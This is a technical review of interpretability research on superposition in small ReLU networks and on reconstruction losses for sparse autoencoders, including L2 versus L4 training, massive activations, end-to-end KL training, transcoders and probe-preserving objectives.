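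*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a version of both results for autoencoders whose decoder is the transpose of the encoder. If the output is linear, superposition can't reduce the squared error by more than storing $d$ features separately does. If the network cubes its outputs, which shrinks small interference much more than a large signal, the reduction from superposition can be on the order of $d^2$ times as large as from storing $d$ features separately. This requires more than $d^3$ features, each extremely rare.

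### The dispute over compressed computation

Most of the debate about whether trained networks share neurons in this way concerns one task. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components. The network receives 100 sparse inputs $x_i$ between −1 and 1 and has to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each, using only 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed random matrix first embeds the inputs in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries this embedding past the neurons to the output. The loss is mean squared error.

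The trained network did better than a baseline that computes 50 of the functions exactly and ignores the rest. This looked like *computation in superposition*, in which a network exploits sparsity to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues instead called it compressed computation because they suspected, but could not confirm, that their network's solution depended less on sparsity than it should.

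Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. One hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, so the copy of the input that reaches output $i$ contains a little of every other input. The neurons have to correct for this as well as computing the ReLUs. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, written with one column per input, their effective target is

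$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E.$$

The off-diagonal entries of this *mixing matrix* are typically about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. The extra term makes the task easier to do well on.

To show this, the researchers trained a simpler network directly on $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ and varied $M$. An active input is uniform between −1 and 1, so the mean of $\text{ReLU}(x)^2$ is 1/6, and the baseline, which ignores half the functions, has an average loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. With $M = 0$, the trained network did not beat this baseline on sparse inputs, which agrees with the rank bound above. With random mixing matrices, the network's advantage over the baseline grew with the standard deviation of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank.

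Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing had only helped gradient descent find a good solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it with $M = 0$. The loss went straight back to the baseline's.

The two tests with $M = 0$ are good evidence that the original network's advantage came from the mixing term, but the explanation is incomplete. Weights built by hand from $M$ alone beat the baseline for some sizes of $M$ but did not match the trained network. The figure of 0.0833 is also exact only for targets without mixing, so it is an approximate standard for the other networks.

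The networks trained with mixing also responded about equally to all 100 features, at roughly 70% of the correct strength. So responding equally to all features isn't enough to establish computation in superposition. The network also has to beat the baseline on a target without mixing.

### Changing the exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, met that condition by changing the loss. They removed the residual connection, which sets $M$ to zero, and made each feature active on 2% of inputs. They then trained networks with several loss exponents and measured the squared error of each of the 100 outputs on inputs where its feature was positive. Heimersheim is also an author of the two earlier papers.

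Under L2, the networks computed half the functions almost perfectly and ignored the others. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times its mean, where an exact split into 50 perfect outputs and 50 ignored ones would give 1. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046, so the error was about equal across features. The fourth power behaved like the other exponents above 2, as one would expect if 2 is the break-even point.

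The trained network's L4 loss was about 1/28 of the baseline's, a smaller reduction than the factor of 90 in the calculation above, which assumes perfectly even interference and a single active feature. The calculation is more accurate for the response to a feature of amplitude 1, giving an output of 0.82 where the trained networks averaged 0.81. The networks' outputs fall short of 1 because a stronger response to the active feature would also increase interference on the other 99 outputs.

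Each feature in the network strongly drives a set of five to seven neurons, its *codeword*, with weights of about 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons are about −0.02, so when the feature is active alone and positive, the ReLU keeps those neurons at zero. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.6 neurons on average, so two codewords typically differ in most of their neurons.

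The output layer is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. When all features have the same leverage, the scaled pseudoinverse is the linear readout that minimizes squared interference. Replacing the trained output layer with it raised the L4 loss by only 15%.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the codewords by moving the neuron values produced by one feature onto the codeword of another. In every pair they tried, the second feature then had the largest output. Their best hand-designed codewords, with five neurons per feature and overlaps kept small, had 1.12 times the trained network's loss. The same kind of design without the step that reduces overlap had 1.67 times the loss. So the choice of codewords has little effect on the loss as long as their overlaps are small.

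This is strong evidence for computation in superposition at one network size. The error was also spread evenly in a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but the researchers did not check the codewords there.

### Four hundred networks

Borobia and colleagues used the same task to measure how the exponent affects linear readability. Their networks compute

$$\hat y = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

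and have to output $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of $F$ inputs. Each input is nonzero with probability 0.01 or 0.02 and then uniform between −1 and 1. The feature matrix $\Phi$ is $W_{\text{in}}$, and $d$ is the number of neurons. Training lasted 50,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The 400 networks include 120 untrained controls with random directions.

The main comparison has two features per neuron. For each group of networks, the table gives $R_{\text{geom}}$, the ratio of the least interference the directions allow to the theoretical floor, and the smallest separability limit $\kappa$ of any feature:

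| Neurons | $R_{\text{geom}}$, L2 | $R_{\text{geom}}$, L4 | $R_{\text{geom}}$, random | Smallest $\kappa$, L2 | Smallest $\kappa$, L4 | Smallest $\kappa$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.019 | 1.000 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.010 | 1.002 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.005 | 1.015 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.003 | 1.065 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

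In an L4 network with 400 neurons, an affine rule can detect any feature when up to about ten features are active, regardless of which ones. In an L2 network of the same size, at least one feature cannot be detected by an affine rule once two features can be active at the same time.

The random directions serve as a control. They come close to the L4 networks on both measures without any training, so most of the gap between L2 and L4 comes from L2's poor performance. Borobia and colleagues estimate that L4 training itself adds one to two active features.

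The leverages explain the values of $R_{\text{geom}}$. In a separate set of networks with 50 neurons and 100 features, leverage ranged from 0.48 to 0.52 under L4 and from 0.009 to 0.994 under L2. If half the features had leverage 0.974 and the other half 0.026, $R_{\text{geom}}$ would be 18.7, almost the same as the average for the L2 networks of that size.

In the same separate set, the mean squared error on the task was 43% higher under L4 (0.00119) than under L2 (0.00083). The L2 figure matches the error expected from ignoring half the functions, since $0.0833 \times 0.01 = 0.00083$. The calculation with equal treatment predicts an increase of 42% when $a = 0.82$. L4 training therefore spreads the error over many outputs, but the total squared error is larger.

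### Recovering the active features

The separability limit covers the worst combination of features. To measure ordinary performance, Borobia and colleagues turn on a random set of $s$ features, compare every output with a threshold, and count the trial as a success only if the detected features exactly match the active ones. Their measure $s_{95}$ is the largest $s$ for which at least 95% of trials succeed at that $s$ and at every smaller value tested. If fewer than 95% of trials succeed with one active feature, $s_{95}$ is 0.

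In the separate set of networks with 50 neurons, $s_{95}$ was 3 under L4 and 0 under L2. The L2 networks correctly identified a single active feature only 49% of the time, close to the rate expected of a network that handles half its features.

These trials use features that are on or off, whereas training used graded amplitudes. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that $s_{95}$ therefore measures what the learned directions support, not how the network performs on its training inputs. It is also coarse, because it takes only whole-number values and a small change near the 95% threshold can move it by one.

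### Why the L2 networks fail

The collapse under L2 happens because the columns of $\Phi$ differ greatly in length. A feature that the network barely uses has a very short column. Suppose feature 1 has the column $(1, 0)$ and feature 2 has the column $(0.1, 0)$. The activation from feature 2 alone then lies between $(0, 0)$, the activation when no features are active, and $(1, 0)$, the activation from feature 1 alone. No affine rule can therefore detect feature 2, even when only one feature is active at a time, so its $\kappa$ is 1.

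In the L2 networks with 50 neurons, the smallest $\kappa$ is 1.0000. Borobia and colleagues interpret this value to mean that two features share a representation. The example shows that two features can have this value without sharing a representation, because the columns of features 1 and 2 have different lengths and a nonlinear rule could tell them apart.

### More features, more activity, frozen directions

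Borobia and colleagues tested how far the result depends on the settings, first by doubling the number of features per neuron to four. L2 still failed, with a smallest $\kappa$ of about 1 and an $s_{95}$ of 0 in all the networks. Under L4, the smallest $\kappa$ fell from 6.0 to 4.3 with 100 neurons and from 8.0 to 5.6 with 200.

The advantage of L4 over random directions also fell by about half, from 1.6 to 0.9 active features with 100 neurons and from 1.8 to 0.9 with 200. Public autoencoders often have 16 or more latents per dimension, so the advantage at two features per neuron is probably a poor estimate of the advantage in those models.

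Training with each feature present in 2% of inputs instead of 1% did not help. With two features per neuron, the smallest $\kappa$ under L4 was about 4.5 at both frequencies for 50 neurons and fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.6, for 200 neurons.

Another experiment compared networks in which training could change both the directions and the output layer, networks with fixed random directions and a trained output layer, and untrained networks. With 200 neurons, the smallest $\kappa$ was 8.1 when both were trainable, 5.9 with fixed directions and 6.3 without training. Training only the output layer cannot change $\kappa$, which by definition depends only on the directions.

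With frozen directions, the trained readout had about 1.9 times the least interference that its directions allow. However, its loss on the objective it was trained to minimise was 4.4 to 4.7 times lower than that of the least-interference readout. The readout with the least interference does not have the lowest loss because $R_{\text{readout}}$ measures squared interference before the ReLU, while training minimises fourth-power error after it.

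When both the feature directions and the readout could change, the conflict almost disappeared. Interference was only 2% to 3% above the minimum for the learned directions, and the least-interference readout had 6.6 to 9.7 times the training loss of the trained one. So the benefit of L4 depends on whether it can move the feature directions, and an autoencoder's loss can't move those of the language model it is trained on.

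### A shrinking lead over random directions

The smallest $\kappa$ grows with width for both L4 networks and random directions, but proportionally faster for random directions. With two features per neuron, the ratio of the L4 value to the random one fell from 1.42 at 50 neurons to 1.36, 1.29 and finally 1.18 at 400. The absolute difference rose from 1.3 active features at 50 neurons to 1.8 at 200, then fell to 1.6 at 400.

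Fitted power laws give growth proportional to $d^{0.41}$ for L4 and $d^{0.50}$ for random directions. The curves would cross at about 3,000 neurons, below the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language-model activation. But Borobia and colleagues don't treat the crossing as a prediction, because other curves fit the four widths equally well and cross elsewhere. Before training the widest networks, they recorded a forecast of 10.79 for the smallest $\kappa$, and the result was 10.51. This supports regular growth over a short range but is weak evidence about widths ten times larger.

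The shrinking lead may reflect a real limit on what training can achieve. It may also come from training every network for 50,000 steps, which gives the largest networks the least training per weight. Varying the number of steps at one width would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Claims the authors withdrew

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the advantage of training grows with width, but this was withdrawn after the widest networks contradicted it. A claim that more frequent features during training raise the smallest $\kappa$ by a third was also withdrawn. It was based on comparing networks with four features per neuron to networks with two, and the matched comparison showed no benefit.

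Two other claims came from a bug in the search for a detection threshold. The search never tried the default threshold, so it could choose a worse one, which lowered the networks' $s_{95}$ by up to five active features with 400 neurons. Fixing the bug removed an apparent disagreement between two measures of recovery, and most of the evidence that the ReLU in trained networks discards information that a linear rule could have used.

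The difference between L2 and L4 remains after these corrections. $R_{\text{geom}}$ and $\kappa$ are computed directly from the weights and involve no detection threshold. $\kappa$ also needed correcting, because the first calculations covered only low-leverage features and missed the worst feature in 8 of the 10 L4 networks with 400 neurons. Recomputing $\kappa$ over every feature showed that the original values were too high by only 0.04 on average at that width.

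### What does not carry over to autoencoders

These networks have at most 400 neurons, and none is a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model. Their features are independent of one another, and their loss compares each feature's output with its correct value. If a network ignores a feature, the error falls on one output, where L4 penalises it heavily.

An autoencoder's loss compares the coordinates of an activation instead. Suppose the autoencoder omits a feature of amplitude 1 whose direction is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate is then off by only 1/64, and L4 penalises this pattern of many small errors least. An L4 loss on coordinates could therefore lower the penalty for omitting such a feature, the opposite of its effect in the small networks.

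The failure under L2 doesn't carry over directly to autoencoders either, because it comes from very short columns and most autoencoders hold every decoder column to length one. Columns of fixed length can still fail by pointing in nearly the same direction. But the released autoencoders, once all their columns had length one, were at most 20% above the floor, whereas the small L2 networks were at 19 to 32 times the floor. So we can't infer from the small networks that squared error ruins the linear readability of autoencoder dictionaries.

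Training otherwise identical autoencoders with L2 and L4 would test this directly. An arXiv search for sparse autoencoders trained with L4 or any other exponent above 2 found none. The closest results used squared error. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines it with an L1 penalty to train 8,192 latents on an image model's activations.

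## Reconstruction losses for sparse autoencoders and what each preserves

Researchers who train autoencoders on language models have kept the exponent in the reconstruction loss at 2 but changed the loss in other ways. Some divide the squared error by the size of the activation. Others compare the language model's outputs instead of its activations, and one recent method compares linear probes' predictions before and after reconstruction.

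### Squared error follows variance

For any $d$ perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of length one,

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^d \big(v_i^\top(x-\hat x)\big)^2.$$

If the reconstruction replaces the activations' component along $v_i$ with its average, the expected squared error from that replacement is the component's variance. Minimizing squared error therefore preserves high-variance directions first.

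A property's readability depends on the size of its effect relative to other variation in the same direction. Suppose property A shifts activations by 10 along one direction and property B shifts them by 0.1 along another, and the noise in each direction is a twentieth of the shift. A probe can detect both equally well. But if A and B are equally common, leaving B's direction out of the reconstruction adds only a ten-thousandth as much squared error as leaving out A's.

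A lower squared error therefore does not necessarily make more properties readable. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a ReLU autoencoder for Pythia-160M with a fine-tuned version that reconstructs activations more accurately. Linear probes on all 16,384 latents averaged 93.69% accuracy over eight tasks for the original and 93.71% for the fine-tuned version. The better reconstruction produced no visible gain, although accuracy that high leaves limited room for improvement.

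### Normalised errors and the balance with sparsity

Three common variants change the scale of the error:

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}, \qquad \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}, \qquad \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2.$$

The first divides every error by the same number, the total variance of the activations, so it doesn't change which errors count most. The second divides each input's error by that input's own squared length. If one activation is 100 times as long as another and both reconstructions are off by 10%, plain squared error gives the longer one 10,000 times as much weight, while the per-input version weights them equally. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-input version to train one dictionary for four language models whose activations differ in scale.

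The third variant, which some open-source code uses, is the unsquared norm of the error. An error ten times as long as another adds ten times as much to the loss, instead of the hundred times it would add with the squared norm.

All three also change how the reconstruction term trades off against the sparsity penalty. Suppose we multiply every activation by $\alpha$. An autoencoder can match this by multiplying its latents and biases by $\alpha$ and leaving its dictionary alone. With squared error and an L1 penalty, the objective becomes

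$$\alpha^2\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\alpha\sum_i z_i = \alpha^2\Big(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\sum_i z_i\Big).$$

Doubling the activations therefore has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. JumpReLU autoencoders often penalise the number of nonzero latents instead. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives their objective as $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$, where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is that number. Rescaling leaves the count unchanged, so the same calculation gives a different answer:

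| Reconstruction loss | Effective L1 weight when activations double | Effective count-penalty weight when activations double |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | half | a quarter |
| Squared error divided by variance or by $\lVert x\rVert_2^2$ | double | unchanged |
| Unsquared norm | unchanged | half |

If later layers have larger activations, a single $\lambda$ will produce different sparsity in different layers, and the loss determines whether later layers are more or less sparse. Averaging the squared errors over coordinates instead of summing them also changes the sparsity, because it multiplies the effective penalty by $d$, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. Comparing two losses at the same $\lambda$ can therefore amount to comparing two levels of sparsity. TopK avoids this problem because it has no sparsity penalty.

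### When one direction dominates

Language models produce some activations with very large values in a few coordinates, mostly at particular token positions. These *massive activations* attract attention from other tokens and often depend little on the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied their effect on squared error and found that, in the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most.

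Let $w_1$ be that direction's share of the variance. The fraction of variance that an autoencoder fails to explain then splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1 U_1 + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}},$$

where $U_1$ is the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained fraction outside it. Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{total}}$ is close to $(1-w_1)U_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. The autoencoders missed 33% of that remainder and still explained 99.96% of the total.

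The dominant direction also takes up latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the autoencoder's 64 active latents had directions at least slightly aligned with it. A fourth-power loss would probably worsen this, because it gives the largest coordinate errors even more weight.

Squared error also can't determine which latents should represent this direction. Delisle and Tan give a simple construction. Take a direction $v$, a perpendicular direction $u$, and two dictionary columns

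$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u.$$

Then a signal of size $a > 0$ along $v$ is exactly

$$a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

for any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees. The sideways parts cancel, so the reconstruction error is always zero. If $\theta$ is 80 degrees, deleting one of the two latents breaks the cancellation and produces a squared error of $8.3a^2$, eight times the squared size of the signal itself. A latent can therefore look extremely important only because another latent has to cancel it.

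This happened in trained autoencoders. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much deleting each one damaged the language model. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK objective raised the proportion with a match from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The two latents above sum to $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when both columns point along $v$, so the penalty determined which of several almost equally accurate dictionaries training found.

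Their remedy for the reconstruction loss is to subtract the dominant component, train the autoencoder on what remains, and then add the component back. This cut the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. Readability changed much less, with the average accuracy of probes on 20 selected latents changing by less than one percentage point in every model.

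Steering succeeded more often with the remedy, but most of the gain came from choosing different latents. Delisle and Tan chose five of the 50 most important latents and changed their values to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the remedy, the success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B and to 7.1% on GPT-2. Leaving latents aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking gave 31.9% and 9.0% without retraining.

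Normalisation reduces the problem when the massive activations fall on a few tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders centre and normalise each token's activation before encoding it. Their unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total unexplained fraction when measured on the original activations, and 1.03 times when measured on the normalised ones. Dropping the first token of each text has a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where it cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7%.

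*Whitening* is more drastic. It rescales the activations so that every principal direction has the same variance, which amounts to training with the loss

$$(x-\hat x)^\top C^{-1}(x-\hat x),$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Leaving out any direction now costs the same. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a regularised version lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved probes on a few latents even though reconstruction got worse.

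### Matching the model's output

Variance is at best an indirect guide to what the language model uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore replaced the activation with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the frozen model, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat y$ with the original probabilities $y$:

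$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The KL divergence is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is zero only when they are identical.

For small errors we can see which ones it penalises. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, with respect to the activation. An error $e = x - \hat x$ changes the logits by about $Je$, up to sign, and

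$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) \approx \tfrac12\,(Je)^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(y)-yy^\top\big)(Je).$$

This is half the variance of the logit changes, with tokens weighted by their probability. An error adds little or nothing to the loss if it has no effect on later layers, if it changes every logit equally, or if it affects only tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability. Errors in a property can meet one of these conditions even when the property is perfectly readable from $x$.

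Braun and colleagues compared three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen to do similar damage to the model's predictions:

| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The KL autoencoder needed fewer than half as many active latents, but it reconstructed the activations of every later layer much less accurately. The model was reaching similar outputs by a different route. The third loss discourages this by adding the squared error at each later layer:

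$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat x^{(k)}-x^{(k)}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $l$ is the layer with the autoencoder, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ is a weight. Errors in later layers then fell close to those of the squared-error autoencoder. Even so, Braun and colleagues found a direction of low importance to the output that the squared-error autoencoder represented faithfully and this one did not.

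They measured how close together the dictionary directions were, but did not measure linear readability directly. The average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher with squared error than with KL alone. The wider separation with KL alone should reduce interference between close neighbours, but a nearest-neighbour average is not enough to calculate each latent's leverage or separability limit.

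End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, obtained most of the benefit by training with squared error first and switching to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL}}.$$

The procedure recomputes $\alpha$ for each batch, so both terms have the same value and the total stays on the scale of the original squared error. An existing sparsity penalty therefore keeps roughly the same relative weight. The gradient computation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant, since otherwise the KL term would cancel out and leave only squared error.

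The fine-tuning closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with reconstructed activations. A rank-2 change to the autoencoder's weights achieved more than half of this improvement. Much of the damage from squared-error training therefore seems to have a simple cause.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects on readability in tests on Gemma-2-2B. ReLU autoencoders improved substantially at sparse probing, which tests whether single latents predict known concepts, but deleting their latents became less effective at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. TopK autoencoders showed smaller and less consistent changes. Those trained end to end throughout matched the fine-tuned ones in prediction loss but scored notably lower on several other tests, including one that checks whether deleting a concept's latents disrupts only the probe for that concept.

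Karvonen suspects that part of this decline occurs because each batch in KL training contains related tokens. KL training needs whole passages, whereas squared-error training can shuffle activations from many texts. In the one check reported, raising the batch size from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the explanation because the check did not cover end-to-end training from the start.

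### Predicting what a layer computes

A *transcoder* also looks beyond the activation, but only as far as the output of one component. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP, the feedforward part of a transformer layer, and predicts the MLP's output. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* gives the loss as

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (Dz + c)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z = \sigma(Ex + e),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The error now counts in proportion to variance in the output. The transcoder gains nothing by representing a property of $x$ that this MLP ignores, even if the property is prominent in $x$ and later layers use it.

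Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. They also tested *skip transcoders*, which add a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}x$ to the prediction so that the latents need not account for the linear part of the computation. They had a language model write explanations of the latents, then measured how often those explanations correctly predicted where the latents were active. On Pythia-160M, with 32 of 32,768 latents active, the predictions were correct 70.2% of the time for the autoencoder, 78.7% for the transcoder and 80.9% for the skip transcoder.

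Probes on a few latents performed about equally well for skip transcoders and autoencoders, with a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers. Paulo and colleagues found this surprising because nothing in the transcoder's loss rewards keeping information about its input. The result makes sense if an MLP responds to many of the same properties the benchmark tests, such as sentiment and language. We can't infer from it how well transcoders preserve properties that the MLP doesn't respond to.

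*Crosscoders* reconstruct several activations from a single sparse code. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used them to follow linguistic features through a language model's training, with one activation $x_c$ for each saved version $c$ of the model. The reconstruction loss is the sum

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c-\hat x_c\rVert_2^2.$$

If one version has larger activations, its errors count more, so the shared code will tend to favour it. Dividing each term by $\lVert x_c\rVert_2^2$, as Ognev and colleagues do, removes this difference in scale between models but not a dominant direction within one model's activations. In Delisle and Tan's tests with crosscoders, removing that direction did much more than normalising each input to make the important latents reproducible.

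### Adding a loss on the logits

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) trains an autoencoder on a language model's unembedding matrix instead of its activations. Each row $w_v$ of this matrix is a linear readout that gives token $v$ its logit, $h^\top w_v$, from the final activation $h$. The autoencoder reconstructs each row with a residual $r_v$, so the logit computed from the reconstructed row is off by $h^\top r_v$.

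Two residuals of the same length can have very different effects. If $h$ has length 100 and $r_v$ has length 0.1, the logit error is 10 when the two vectors are parallel and zero when they are perpendicular. He and colleagues therefore added a second term to the squared error on the rows:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\frac{h^\top r_{v}}{h^\top w_{v}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $v$ is the token with the highest logit for $h$, and a small floor keeps the denominator away from zero. This penalises relative error in one particular readout for each activation.

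Good reconstruction of the rows still didn't guarantee good logits. For Gemma-4-E2B, the reconstructed matrix captured most of the variance in the rows but kept the same top token on only 33% of activations. He and colleagues also tried to identify which sense of a word was meant from the dictionary features' contributions to the word's logit. Using all the contributions gave 94.7% accuracy on Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 95.8% for the full activation. The dictionary therefore kept nearly all of the information about word sense, but the test didn't include a dictionary trained without the logit term, so we can't tell how much that term contributed.

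### Preserving the predictions of linear probes

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) builds linear readability into the loss. The "decoder" in the title is a linear readout that a researcher fits to the activations, not the autoencoder's matrix $D$.

Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $y$ be a list of $n$ target values, such as the amplitude of some property on each input. *Ridge regression* finds the weights $w$ that minimise

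$$\frac1n\lVert Xw-y\rVert_2^2 + \rho\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term penalises large weights. The fitted readout's predictions are $K_X y$, where

$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1}X^\top$$

is the *ridge prediction operator*. It depends only on the activations and the penalty $\rho$, and it turns any list of targets into the predictions of the best readout for those targets. If the rows of $\hat X$ are the reconstructions, the distortion for target $y$ is

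$$\lVert K_Xy - K_{\hat X}y\rVert_2^2.$$

The method fits a separate readout to $\hat X$, so it compares what probes could predict before and after reconstruction. If every target direction counts equally, the overall distortion is $\lVert K_X-K_{\hat X}\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

### Equal error, different readouts

Deshpande proves that squared error and L0 don't determine this distortion. The example has two activations in two dimensions. Let $X$ be the identity matrix and consider the reconstructions

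$$\hat X_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat X_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have a squared error of 0.25. With the identity as the dictionary, each activation uses one latent in both cases, so L0 is also the same. Setting $n\rho = 1$ gives

$$K_X = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{\hat X_1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.69&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{\hat X_2} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.69\end{pmatrix}.$$

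For the target $(1,0)$, the distortion is 0.037 with the first reconstruction and zero with the second, and these values swap for $(0,1)$. In the general proof, an entry $t$ in the reconstruction produces the entry $t^2/(t^2+2\rho)$ in the operator. This increases with $t$, so the example works for any positive ridge penalty.

In this example the distorted prediction is the better one, because where the target is 1, the original probe predicts 0.5 and the probe on the first reconstruction predicts 0.69. Distortion measures any change in the predictions, including an improvement. But the same argument applies when information is lost. If one reconstruction erases the first coordinate and the other erases the second, they again have the same squared error and L0, but each loses a readout that the other keeps.

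### What it costs to omit a direction

Deshpande compares the two losses in a simplified problem where the reconstruction can be any matrix of rank at most $r$, with no sparsity. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of $X$, which measure how much the activations extend along each of its principal directions. Omitting direction $i$ then costs

$$\sigma_i^2 \;\text{ under squared error,} \qquad \left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+n\rho}\right)^2 \;\text{ under the ridge distortion.}$$

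The second formula follows because $K_X$ has eigenvalues $q_i = \sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+n\rho)$. If $\hat X$ has rank at most $r$, so does $K_{\hat X}$. The best rank-$r$ approximation to $K_X$ keeps the $r$ largest eigenvalues, leaving a squared Frobenius error equal to the sum of the squares of the others.

The two costs grow very differently:

| $\sigma_i^2/(n\rho)$ | Squared-error cost, in units of $n\rho$ | Ridge distortion |
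|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.998 |

Once a direction is strong enough for a regularised probe to read it well, making it stronger hardly increases the loss from omitting it in the reconstruction. A direction with massive activations would therefore count only slightly more than an ordinary strong one. Very weak directions still count for little, because the ridge penalty limits how much probes can use them.

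Both penalties rise with $\sigma_i$, so both losses keep the same directions in this simplified problem. Any difference in what a sparse autoencoder keeps must come from something the simplification leaves out, such as the limit on active latents or the overlap between dictionary directions.

Giving some targets more weight can change the order of priority among directions. If the targets along direction $i$ have weight $\omega_i$, omitting that direction increases the loss by $\omega_i q_i^2$. In the table, the direction with value 1 would need a little over 3.3 times the weight of the direction with value 10 to take priority over it. The formula holds when the targets and the activations have the same principal directions.

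### The combined objective

The ridge distortion can't replace squared error completely. Deshpande shows that it is zero whenever $XX^\top = \hat X\hat X^\top$, a condition that still holds if we rotate all the activations together. New probes would fit the rotated activations just as well, but the language model's later layers, whose weights are fixed, could not use them. The full objective keeps both terms:

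$$\alpha\,\frac{\lVert X-\hat X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert (K_X-K_{\hat X})Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_XY\rVert_F^2} + \text{sparsity term}.$$

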